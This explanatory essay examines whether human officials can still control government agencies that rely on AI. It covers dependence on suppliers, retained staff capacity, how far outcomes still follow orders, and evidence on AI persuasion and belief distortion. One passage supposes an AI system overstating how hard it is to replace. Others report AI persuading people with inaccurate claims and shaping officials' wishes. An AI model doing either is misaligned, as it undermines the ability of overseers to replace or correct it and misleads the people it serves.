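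Any leverage belonged to Anthropic, not to Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court's finding that "the company encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges disagreed about whether that made Anthropic a risk, but they did not treat the restrictions as coming from Claude itself. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

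The appeals court cited occasions on which Claude had supposedly refused government requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved these problems, which suggests that its engineers could change the model's behaviour when they wanted to. If they had tried and failed, and the department could neither do the work without Claude nor replace it, the refusals would have been evidence that the model itself, and not just its supplier, had power over the department.

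Dependence on an AI system is only evidence that the system itself governs if it also makes consequential decisions and nobody at the agency or the supplier can redirect it within a reasonable time. Substitution time measures only how long it takes to remove the system, so it doesn't show whether anyone can redirect it. Somebody still controls a system that takes five years to replace but follows a new instruction within days.

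| Case | Hard to do without | Settles decisions | People can redirect it | Who or what governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Yes | No | Yes | People |
| Claude at the Pentagon | For some months | Unclear | Yes, mainly through Anthropic | People, with some leverage for the supplier |
| Benefits system whose vendor refuses to change it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only the vendor | The vendor |
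| Benefits system that nobody can change or replace | Yes | Yes | No | The system |

The Pentagon's entry should be "unclear". The military says people make the final decisions. But the BBC's sources describe officials feeding satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models to identify potential targets, and using the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A commander who reads only the brief may depend heavily on what the model put in it, and no public evidence shows how often commanders looked beyond the brief.

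Unlike an electricity grid, an AI system could also affect how hard it is to remove. If a minister asks how long it would take to stop using the current system, her officials may well ask the system itself. An overestimate that nobody checks would keep the system in place whether or not it was deliberate. An agency can guard against this by recording who drafted its exit plan and asking people with no access to the system to make a separate estimate.

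Low dependence on an AI system is stronger evidence that the system doesn't govern than high dependence is that it does. If a service can replace its AI system within a month and still perform acceptably, that system has little power over it. But the replacement may be another AI system that makes much the same decisions. The Pentagon replaced Claude largely with models from other developers. If three of them now divide the classified work equally, the concentration index has dropped from 10,000 to about 3,300, but AI may be doing just as much of the work as before.

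## Whether officials could still do the work without AI

Retained capacity is the share of required work that staff could do to an acceptable standard with the AI switched off. It bears directly on whether people can take decisions back. An agency with several AI suppliers but no staff who can judge a claim can change systems but still needs one, so the Pentagon's switch between AI systems shows little about whether its analysts could have gone back to doing the work themselves.

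Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their "reversibility capacity", which means assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of human agency accelerated. To do so, an organisation has to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the arrangements through which people deliberate. An office that decides cases needs four things:

- Staff: enough people to handle the cases, or at least the urgent ones.
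- Skill: the ability to read a file, apply the rules and reach a decision that would survive an appeal.
- Records and procedures: files that a person can find and open, and instructions that don't assume software will do half the steps.
- Legal power: someone with the authority to switch the system off, and permission to decide cases by hand.

The skill of the staff makes little difference if nobody has the legal power to turn the system off, and this power is easy to overlook. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. But a manager may not dare to press the button if the law gives her 30 days to decide each claim and her staff would need 200 without the system. An agency can check by asking who could order the system off tomorrow, under which rule, and which deadlines the office would then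 miss.

### An eight-week interruption

Suppose an office must decide 10,000 cases a week and has 50 staff who can each decide 40 a week without AI. Together they can decide 2,000, so retained capacity is 20%. If the AI stops for eight weeks, the backlog grows by 8,000 cases a week to 64,000. When the AI returns, the office can decide 11,000 cases a week, which is 1,000 more than arrive, so it needs 64 weeks to clear the backlog.

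In general, if $W$ cases arrive each week, retained capacity is $c$, the interruption lasts $t$ weeks and the office has spare capacity of $s$ cases a week afterwards, then

$$\text{weeks to clear the backlog} = \frac{(1-c)\,W\,t}{s}.$$

Most of the waiting happens after the system is working again. Adding up the backlog over all 72 weeks gives about 2.3 million case-weeks of delay, 89% of them during the recovery. An office that can't afford more staff could therefore still reduce the delay by buying more spare capacity for the recovery. With 4,000 spare cases a week instead of 1,000, it would clear the backlog in 16 weeks.

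A retained capacity of 20% may also be enough for a while if staff take the most urgent cases first. If 1,500 of the 10,000 weekly cases concern people about to lose their income, staff can decide all of those and 500 others. The office should therefore report retained capacity separately for urgent and routine work.

The 20% figure is right only if the other requirements are met. If a quarter of the decisions that staff make unaided are below standard, retained capacity is 15%. If staff can open the files for only 1,000 cases a week, retained capacity can't exceed 10%. The benefits agency from the earlier sections, whose 20 officials could send 480 letters a day instead of 8,000, has a retained capacity of 6% at best.

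### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why skill tends to be missing when people most need it. Her main examples were industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls. Designers automated the work partly because they thought people unreliable, but the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate still fell to people. Operators also had to take over when the controls failed. By then they were out of practice and usually facing an uncommon problem, so they needed more skill than someone who ran the plant by hand every day.

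Bainbridge also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work manually, and that later operators would not have that experience. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

The same could happen at a benefits agency. If AI decides 95 claims out of 100 and passes the five hardest to an official, new recruits never learn on easy claims. Their older colleagues can handle the hard claims because they spent years on the easy ones. The agency may seem to have kept its expertise until those colleagues retire.

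Research on airline pilots supports part of this. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots flying an approach by hand in simulators. Pilots with less recent practice flew less accurately, and recent practice mattered more than how long ago they had trained. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The trouble with mental tasks is more worrying for a government office, because nearly all of its work is mental.

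### What happened to doctors when the AI was off

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some dates and not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

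In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 examinations they performed without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, which is better than 22.4% but no better than the doctors had managed before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit that earlier trials attributed to AI may have come from doctors doing worse without it. An agency could make the same mistake if it first compared its staff's work with and without AI after they had grown used to it. It should therefore measure their unaided work before introducing AI.

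The Polish result may have other explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The increase came mainly because Poland suspended its cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which can strongly affect what they find. The doctors still found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

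Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters for how easily they could go back to working without AI. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a spot might recover her old habits within days of losing the software, but one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs retraining. The Polish study can't distinguish between the two, because the AI was repeatedly switched back on.

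Two other studies found no decline. At a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed results for 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas remained good at it in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted polyps of at least 5 mm rather than adenomas. The 13 doctors in their study worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations.

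| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Most of the improvement that the inexperienced Norwegian doctors seem to have kept disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The result for the experienced doctors offers limited reassurance, because its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

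So it is still unclear whether a few months or years of AI use makes experienced people worse at this task. All of these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before the studies began, and none of the three studies tested people who had never worked without AI. Bainbridge's argument is mainly about that group, which will eventually include everyone.

Theoretical models lead to stronger conclusions than the data do. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how capability and delegation affect each other. It assumes that people need some capability and practice to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. The model has a critical threshold, which is plausible because people who have lost most of a skill have little left to build on. But the threshold follows from assumptions about learning, and nobody has observed a government agency crossing one.

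### Too few people to review

Some American officials already say they lack the staff to check what AI does. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back. At the Department of Transportation, Ankur Saini argued that people would have to get out of the loop for the most ambitious uses, because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor". FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* also quotes officials from the Department of Energy and the Medicare agency who say they will never take people out of the loop.

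Workforce figures support Rojas's claim that the department has lost a lot of people. The department's inspector general counted 110,384 employees on 11 January 2025, of whom 20,306 had left by mid-June (USDA OIG 2025). Agri-Pulse calculated a net loss of 18,596 employees in the year to November, about 19% of the September 2024 workforce. KBIA's *USDA lost 24,000 workers under Trump, hurting critical resources for farmers* (2026) reports a reduction of nearly 27% between September 2024 and December 2025. The Food and Nutrition Service, which runs food benefits, went from about 1,750 employees to 1,200. Across the federal government, OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026) shows 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than in January 2025.

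None of these figures measures retained capacity, because they don't show how many of the people who left used to decide cases, or how many of those who stayed could decide them. A net figure also counts a new recruit as a full replacement for someone with 20 years' experience. More people may leave as the department relocates offices. *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reported in August that the department had not studied how many.

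The cuts were also a political decision, not a result of AI. A minister who wants to switch the AI off will have the same trouble finding people to do the work, whatever the reason the previous staff left. But if an agency loses a quarter of its staff and then adopts AI to cope, it would be wrong to attribute its low retained capacity to the AI.

Rojas would let agents run without a person only with minimal privileges and a really good framework for managing risk. He said USDA had a well-protected network, but its inspector general found that the department had missed an April 2026 deadline for minimum risk practices on its critical AI systems. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that 73 of 82 AI uses lacked the required authorisation to operate. The department has agreed to reforms, but for now it lacks enough reviewers and enough of the safeguards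 that might partly replace them.

"Untenable" can also mean that nobody has budgeted for it. The unit Saini described handles about 500,000 inspections a year. Having a person review each one for ten minutes would take around 83,000 hours, the work of roughly 50 full-time staff. A department might reasonably decide to spend the money on something else, but it should present this as a spending choice. Saini suggested handing over the benign decisions first, which would leave fewer for people to review.

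### How to run an AI-off exercise

An agency can test whether its staff could still do the work without AI by switching it off for some of them and measuring how much they get done. The office with 50 staff might run this test for two weeks with ten people chosen at random. It shouldn't ask for volunteers, because they are likely to be the ones who still feel confident working without AI.

The ten officials in the exercise have to work without any of the AI they normally use. If the search tool that finds the relevant documents stays on, the exercise tests only whether they can decide a case that software has already prepared. The system can keep running in the background with its output hidden, so that any case they don't finish goes back to the ordinary queue and no claimant loses a payment.

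If staff have a month's warning of an exercise in working without AI, they can reread the manual and managers can tidy the files, so the result shows what the office could do if it planned to stop using AI. A real failure comes without warning. The agency could announce the first exercise, hold later ones without notice, and compare the results to see how much depends on preparation.

A one-day trial without AI is too short, because staff can work on files they already know. Output may also start low while people look for forms, rise as they get back into practice, and fall again as they tire. A two-week trial should show most of these changes if the agency records output daily. A longer benchmark comes from American federal continuity rules from 2017, under which agencies were to resume essential functions within 12 hours of a disruption and keep them going for up to 30 days.

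**Quality standard.** An independent panel rereads a sample of the decisions without knowing who made them. The agency should set the standard beforehand, based on how well staff performed before it adopted the AI. If it uses the AI's current accuracy as the standard, measured retained capacity will fall every time the AI improves, even if staff perform as well as before.

Ten people's share of the work over two weeks is 4,000 cases. If they decide 800 without AI, and the panel finds about 90% of these acceptable, retained capacity is 720 out of 4,000, or 18%. This average may hide a large difference between older and newer staff.

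| Staff | Cases each per week | Acceptable | Retained capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five who worked there before the AI | 55 | 95% | 26% |
| Five hired since | 25 | 80% | 10% |
| All ten | 40 | 90% | 18% |

If nothing else changes, the office's completion rate without AI will drop from 18% to 10% as the older half of the staff retires. Neither a headcount nor an exercise that reported only the total would reveal this. Staff should also note why they couldn't finish a case, because missing records and missing skills need different remedies.

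Repeating the exercise will probably improve the result, because it gives people practice. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI off for this purpose, and separate audits of how well staff work with and without it. Switching can be simple, since the Polish centres did it by calendar date.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment, come closest to an unannounced test of whether a whole organisation can work without its computers. One in May 2021 made Ireland's health service shut down its computers, and hospital staff went back to pen and paper. The attackers handed over a decryption key within about a week, but the consultancy PwC's review for the health service (2021) found that restoring nearly all the applications still took four months. The German district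 of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, which criminals attacked that July, was at first unable to pay some social benefits and stayed in a declared state of disaster for nearly seven months.

The doctors and clerks in these cases had lost their records but still knew how to do their jobs. If an AI system failed and the databases survived, staff who had only ever approved drafts would have every file but not know what to do with it. Recoveries from ransomware therefore help estimate how long it takes to restore records and clear backlogs, but they would make most offices look more capable than an AI-off exercise would.

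### Which skills are worth keeping

One objection is that societies have long abandoned skills once machines took over, and have usually been right to. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots. They argue that doctors who no longer search every frame of video can attend to other things, such as inspecting hard-to-see parts of the colon, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities people need when the software fails or misleads them. Keeping enough staff to do all the work without AI would also be very expensive. The office in the example would have to employ 250 people to do what 50 can do with AI, and would lose most of the savings that justified buying it.

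Officials don't need to keep every skill to stay in control. A tax office that can't add up its accounts by hand hasn't lost control, because sums have agreed answers that anyone can check with another calculator. But if nobody at an agency can judge whether someone is fit to work, nobody there can tell whether the AI does it well, or explain to a supplier what should change.

A model by Acemoglu (2026) gives another reason for caution. People in the model who learn things for themselves also add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone uses. Good AI advice improves their decisions today but weakens their reason to learn. If the advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though each person still gets excellent advice. The most accurate AI is therefore not always the best for society. This result is theoretical, and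 an agency can partly avoid the problem by paying staff to learn, which no one does in the model.

To take decisions back from AI, an agency mainly needs people who can decide an ordinary case from the raw file, recognise a wrong outcome, and turn a change of policy into instructions that others can follow. Speed, drafting letters and remembering form numbers matter much less. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, said at the event where Rojas spoke that agencies need the expertise to say "that's not right".

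The agency also needs people who can teach. Suppose each experienced official can train two newcomers in six months, who can then do the same. An office with 50 experienced officials would have 150 after six months and 450 after a year, more than the 250 it needs to work without AI. If only five still know the work, the office would have 45 after a year and wouldn't reach 250 until the end of the second. Real training would be slower, since the teachers also have cases to decide, and the agency would need money and recruits.

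Keeping a group of experienced officials in practice costs far less than keeping 250, but the expense is easy to cut when budgets are tight. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes protected budgets for this kind of capacity and argues that an institution under pressure will never find it rational to rebuild lost expertise. The paper's simulations, in which human capacity passes the point of no return within 15 to 35 years, depend too much on assumed values to serve as a forecast. The budget problem doesn't depend on the simulations, because an office that has gone five years without an interruption will struggle to justify paying people to do by hand what the software does in seconds.

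## Whether outcomes still change when people want them to

An agency can have experienced staff, several suppliers and attentive approvers, yet keep deciding cases the same way after a minister tells it to change. Another agency may use AI to decide every claim, but people still govern it if its decisions change promptly and accurately whenever ministers or courts change the rules. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by measuring the steering response, which is the size and speed of the change that follows an order.

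### Power as a difference in what happens

Dahl turns his definition of power, getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do, into a subtraction. Let $p_1$ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and $p_2$ the probability that B does so anyway. The amount of A's power is

$$M = p_1 - p_2.$$

In Robert Dahl's example, the US Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 10% chance if he doesn't, so the president's power is 0.3. Someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, because they would have done so anyway.

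Suppose two benefits agencies let AI decide every claim. Each has an AI share of 100% and an override rate of zero, and each grants 60% of claims, which its minister is content with. If both ministers instead wanted 80% of claims granted, the first agency's system would grant 80%, but the second's would still grant 60%. The first system carries out the minister's policy, while the second sets the grant rate regardless of what she wants. This year's records can't distinguish the two systems, because they differ only in what would happen if someone wanted a different result.

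Dahl limits his definition to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments. The steering response fits that limit because it measures a minister's power over an agency, whoever or whatever does the agency's work. A low value shows that her power is weak, but not whether the obstacle is the AI system, its vendor or a stubborn manager.

Dahl also requires that A's action come before B's response. In his example, the president of the fictional XYZ Corporation secures compliance with every policy he announces, but the head of sales had first proposed each one to him. Similarly, a minister whose orders always take effect may be announcing what her AI system had already proposed. An agency should therefore record who first suggested each order and when, and calculate the steering response separately for orders that originated with people.

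### Measuring the steering response

Suppose a minister issues a rule that should raise the share of claims granted by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%, and the share rises by 5 points. The steering response is 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. If grants would have risen by 3 points anyway, because unemployment was rising, only 2 points are due to the order and the response is 0.1. In general,

$$\text{steering response at time } t = \frac{\text{change by time } t - \text{change that would have happened anyway}}{\text{change the order should have produced}}.$$

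The denominator, the change the new rule should produce, needs an independent estimate. Officials can take 400 old claims and decide each by hand, first under the old rule and then under the new one. If 80 of them change from refusal to grant, the new rule should raise the grant rate by 20 percentage points, give or take about 4. If the order actually raised it by 5 points, the response is between 0.21 and 0.31. The officials shouldn't use the AI system to decide these claims, because a system that misreads the new rule would also predict too small a change, which would make the response look higher than it is.

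The delay needs recording as well, because a single early reading can be misleading.

| Months after the order | Agency A: rise in points | Agency A: response | Agency B: rise in points | Agency B: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 18 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.25 |

Agency B looks more obedient after a month, but after a year it has stopped at a quarter of the change the minister ordered, while agency A has made nearly all of it. An agency could report how much of the ordered change it had made by fixed dates, and how long it took to reach half.

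Grants can also rise by the intended amount even when some go to the wrong people. If the new rule should turn 200 refusals in every 1,000 claims into grants, and grants rise by 200, the response is 1. But if only 120 of the new grants went to people the rule was meant to help, the minister achieved only 60% of the change she wanted. The response can also be negative. Dahl describes a father whose requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming. Similarly, a rule meant to increase grants could reduce them if it came with a form that claimants couldn't understand.

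Dahl gives a reason not to average an agency's responses to many orders into one score. He can get ten students to attend an exam they would rather skip, and the local police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. He sees no valid way to say who has more power, because the scope, the number of people and the change in probability don't reduce to one scale. Similarly, if an agency fully obeys an order about the wording of letters and ignores one about who gets money, an average response of 0.5 is not a useful description of how it responds.

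### Natural tests and the human baseline

Governments issue orders all the time, so nobody needs to invent them to measure the response. Each source of orders has its own advantages and problems.

A new minister's order usually has a clear date and a stated purpose. If she introduces it in some regions before others, the regions still waiting show what would have happened without it. The effects of an election are harder to isolate, because a new government changes many policies at once and may have won because the economy was already changing. Agencies may also adjust before anyone orders them to, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions suggests. If grants rise by 8 points between the election and the order, a researcher who starts counting on the day of the order will miss that rise. Court orders have the advantage that judges, not the agency, decide their timing. They are often specific,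 and the winning side has a reason to check compliance, but they tend to concern unusual failures.

Two cases from earlier sections give rough estimates. The Pentagon had reportedly moved 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's products after about six and a half months, which would be a response of 0.9 at that point. Poland stopped using its software for sorting the unemployed about a year after the Constitutional Court's ruling. Both cases concern whether a system is used at all, which is easier to observe than whether the decisions of a system still in use have changed.

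A response of 0.25 is alarming only if people would have achieved more. Human staff also misunderstand new rules, wait for the next minister, or apply a policy they dislike as narrowly as they can. Suppose the order goes to similar offices with and without AI, and after a year the AI offices have reached 0.25 and the others 0.55. The gap of 0.3 may be due to AI. If both groups had stopped at 0.25, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as a budget too small to pay the extra grants.

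The comparison could easily favour AI, because software can apply a new rule in every office overnight, while human staff need training and forget things. But very high obedience also has a drawback. Kulveit and colleagues count a clerk's freedom to apply a harsh rule gently among the ways people keep influence over a state, and an agency that carries out every order at once has lost that freedom. The steering response shows how much control the people giving the orders have, but not whether the orders reflect what the public wants. Political scientists have argued for two decades over how to measure that.

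### Whose wishes does policy follow?

They call the quantity responsiveness, the association between public support for a policy and the chance that the government adopts it. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the standard equation:

$$\text{Policy} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{Preferences} + e.$$

The slope $\beta$ measures responsiveness. The constant $\alpha$ shows whether government does more or less than the public wants overall, and $e$ is everything else.

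The best-known data come from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who collected polls on 1,779 possible policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether it became law within four years. The slope relating support to adoption was 0.49 for the 90th percentile and 0.31 for the 10th, so policy seemed to follow both groups. But the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support at the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.94 with support at the 50th, so people in the middle would get most of what they wanted even if government responded only to the affluent.

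Gilens dealt with this by keeping only the policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. On those policies, outcomes followed the preferences of the affluent and were almost unrelated to what poorer people wanted. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Bashir stresses in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that this is a claim about causes. Gilens and Page argued that when average citizens get what they want, it is "democracy by coincidence", not that outcomes match the wishes of the wealthy much better than everyone else's.

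The first dispute was about how much this matters. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that even where middle and high earners disagree, policy is about where it would be if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent, because the policies one group likes most tend to be the other's favourites too. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that the affluent are twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favour. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, pointed out that this result rests on 5.1% of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate on those policies would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

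In 2026 Enns went further, arguing that keeping only the policies with a gap had produced the central finding. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. An example with four invented policies shows how this works.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
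|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent like it more | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Affluent like it more | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Poor like it more | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Poor like it more | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Within each pair, 30 points more support among the poor goes with a 15-point higher chance of adoption, a slope of 0.5. The slope for the affluent is also 0.5. Across all four, the slope is zero for the poor and 0.6 for the affluent. A researcher who saw only the combined figures would conclude that government ignores the poor.

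*Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires* (2026), an exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows that researchers still disagree about whether policy favors the affluent. At any given level of support, a policy is more likely to pass if the affluent like it more than others do. Gelman thinks this is close to what people had taken Gilens to mean. Enns answers that this is a difference in the intercept, $\alpha$, not in responsiveness, and that politicians are unlikely to track the gap between two groups' opinions. Gelman and Enns agree that the data can't show how much influence the very rich have, because the data measure affluence at the 90th percentile, where a family earned about $155,000 in 2022. Enns also concedes that the data can't show whether responsiveness differs between groups. He finds only that policy reflects the preferences of the public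 as a whole.

Two rules fit all four numbers for the invented policies exactly. Government might respond equally to everyone but give an advantage to policies the affluent like more. Or it might follow the rule "5 plus 0.75 times affluent support minus 0.25 times poor support", under which support from the poor lowers a policy's chances. The rules differ in what would happen if poor people changed their minds and the affluent didn't, and only such a change could show which one government follows.

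It is hard to infer AI's influence from correlations. If a system's proposals match what ministers want 94% of the time, outcomes will track both, and the cases where they match can't show which one the agency follows. The cases where they differ are informative but rare, and they may be unusual in other ways. This is a strong reason to prefer natural tests, in which someone's wishes change on a known date while the system stays the same.

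Researchers should also compare people's wishes with outcomes one policy at a time. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that scores summarising people's views on a single scale from liberal to conservative measure how consistently they take one side, not what they want. A voter who wants much higher pensions and much harsher sentences scores as a moderate. If a government left both policies unchanged, it would seem to match her views even though she wanted both to change.

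### When AI has shaped the wishes

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) defines collective self-determination by two conditions: institutions respond to what people want, and people can form and revise their wishes without systematic distortion. The steering response covers only the first condition, because it takes people's wishes as given.

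AI can distort the evidence of what people want even if their wishes don't change. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a public consultation in which people use AI to write their submissions. Officials used to take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared strongly. Once anyone can produce one in a minute, officials may misjudge what the public wants even if every submission is genuine.

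The case is harder when the wishes themselves come from AI. Suppose a minister reads AI briefings for a year, becomes convinced that benefits are too generous and orders cuts. The agency carries them out in full, so the steering response is 1. If she would not have wanted the cuts without the briefings, the AI has determined the outcome through her. A high steering response makes this worse, because anything that changes her wishes then changes the agency's decisions too.

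### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can change what people want. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, or £10 if they were ordinary members of the public.

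| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

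Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, this lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner had made things up.

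The effect had mostly faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations was gone too. This is reassuring about single conversations, but a temporary shift can still decide a vote held soon afterwards, and an official who consults AI every day has many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

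The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The experiments therefore show what AI can do when someone gives it a goal. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. In that case, the companies would be ruling through the AI.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

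Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happens when nobody has set out to persuade. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using Anthropic's models to filter and rate them so that no person had to read the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

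They looked for three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion, where the AI may lead someone to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is following him.
- Value judgement distortion, where someone hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on his values, such as sending a break-up message the AI wrote.

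Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe type, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential for any of the three types appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on society and culture, the group closest to politics. The figure was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use.

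These figures count conversations in which distortion could happen. Signs that it had happened were rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Sharma and colleagues found none for value judgements, but their method relied on people saying in the same conversation that they regretted what they had done or believed. It would miss someone whose values the AI had really changed, because that person would have nothing to regret.

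In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way to detect the problem. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

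The study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation in isolation, so it can't track a person over months or show what they valued before they started using the product. It also covers private life much more than government, so it gives no estimate of how often AI changes what officials or voters want from the state.

### Whether any measure of preferences could settle it

A survey alone can't show whether outcomes still change when people want them to, because even sincere answers come after the AI has influenced people. Dahl's subtraction can still measure that influence if it is applied to what people want instead of to outcomes. Suppose an agency asks 400 officials whether a benefit rule should be stricter, and a lottery decides which half consult the AI first. If 65% of those who consulted it want a stricter rule, compared with 50% of those who didn't, the AI has raised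 support by 15 percentage points.

That number measures influence, not whether the influence was improper. The AI may have told officials about a kind of fraud they hadn't known of, and a good newspaper article might have changed their views just as much. The agency can learn more by checking whether the AI's claims were true, giving the officials the best opposing case, and asking them again some months later. If the claims were false and the officials change back once they hear the other side, it is reasonable to say that the AI misled them. They have probably learned something if the claims were true and the shift lasts.

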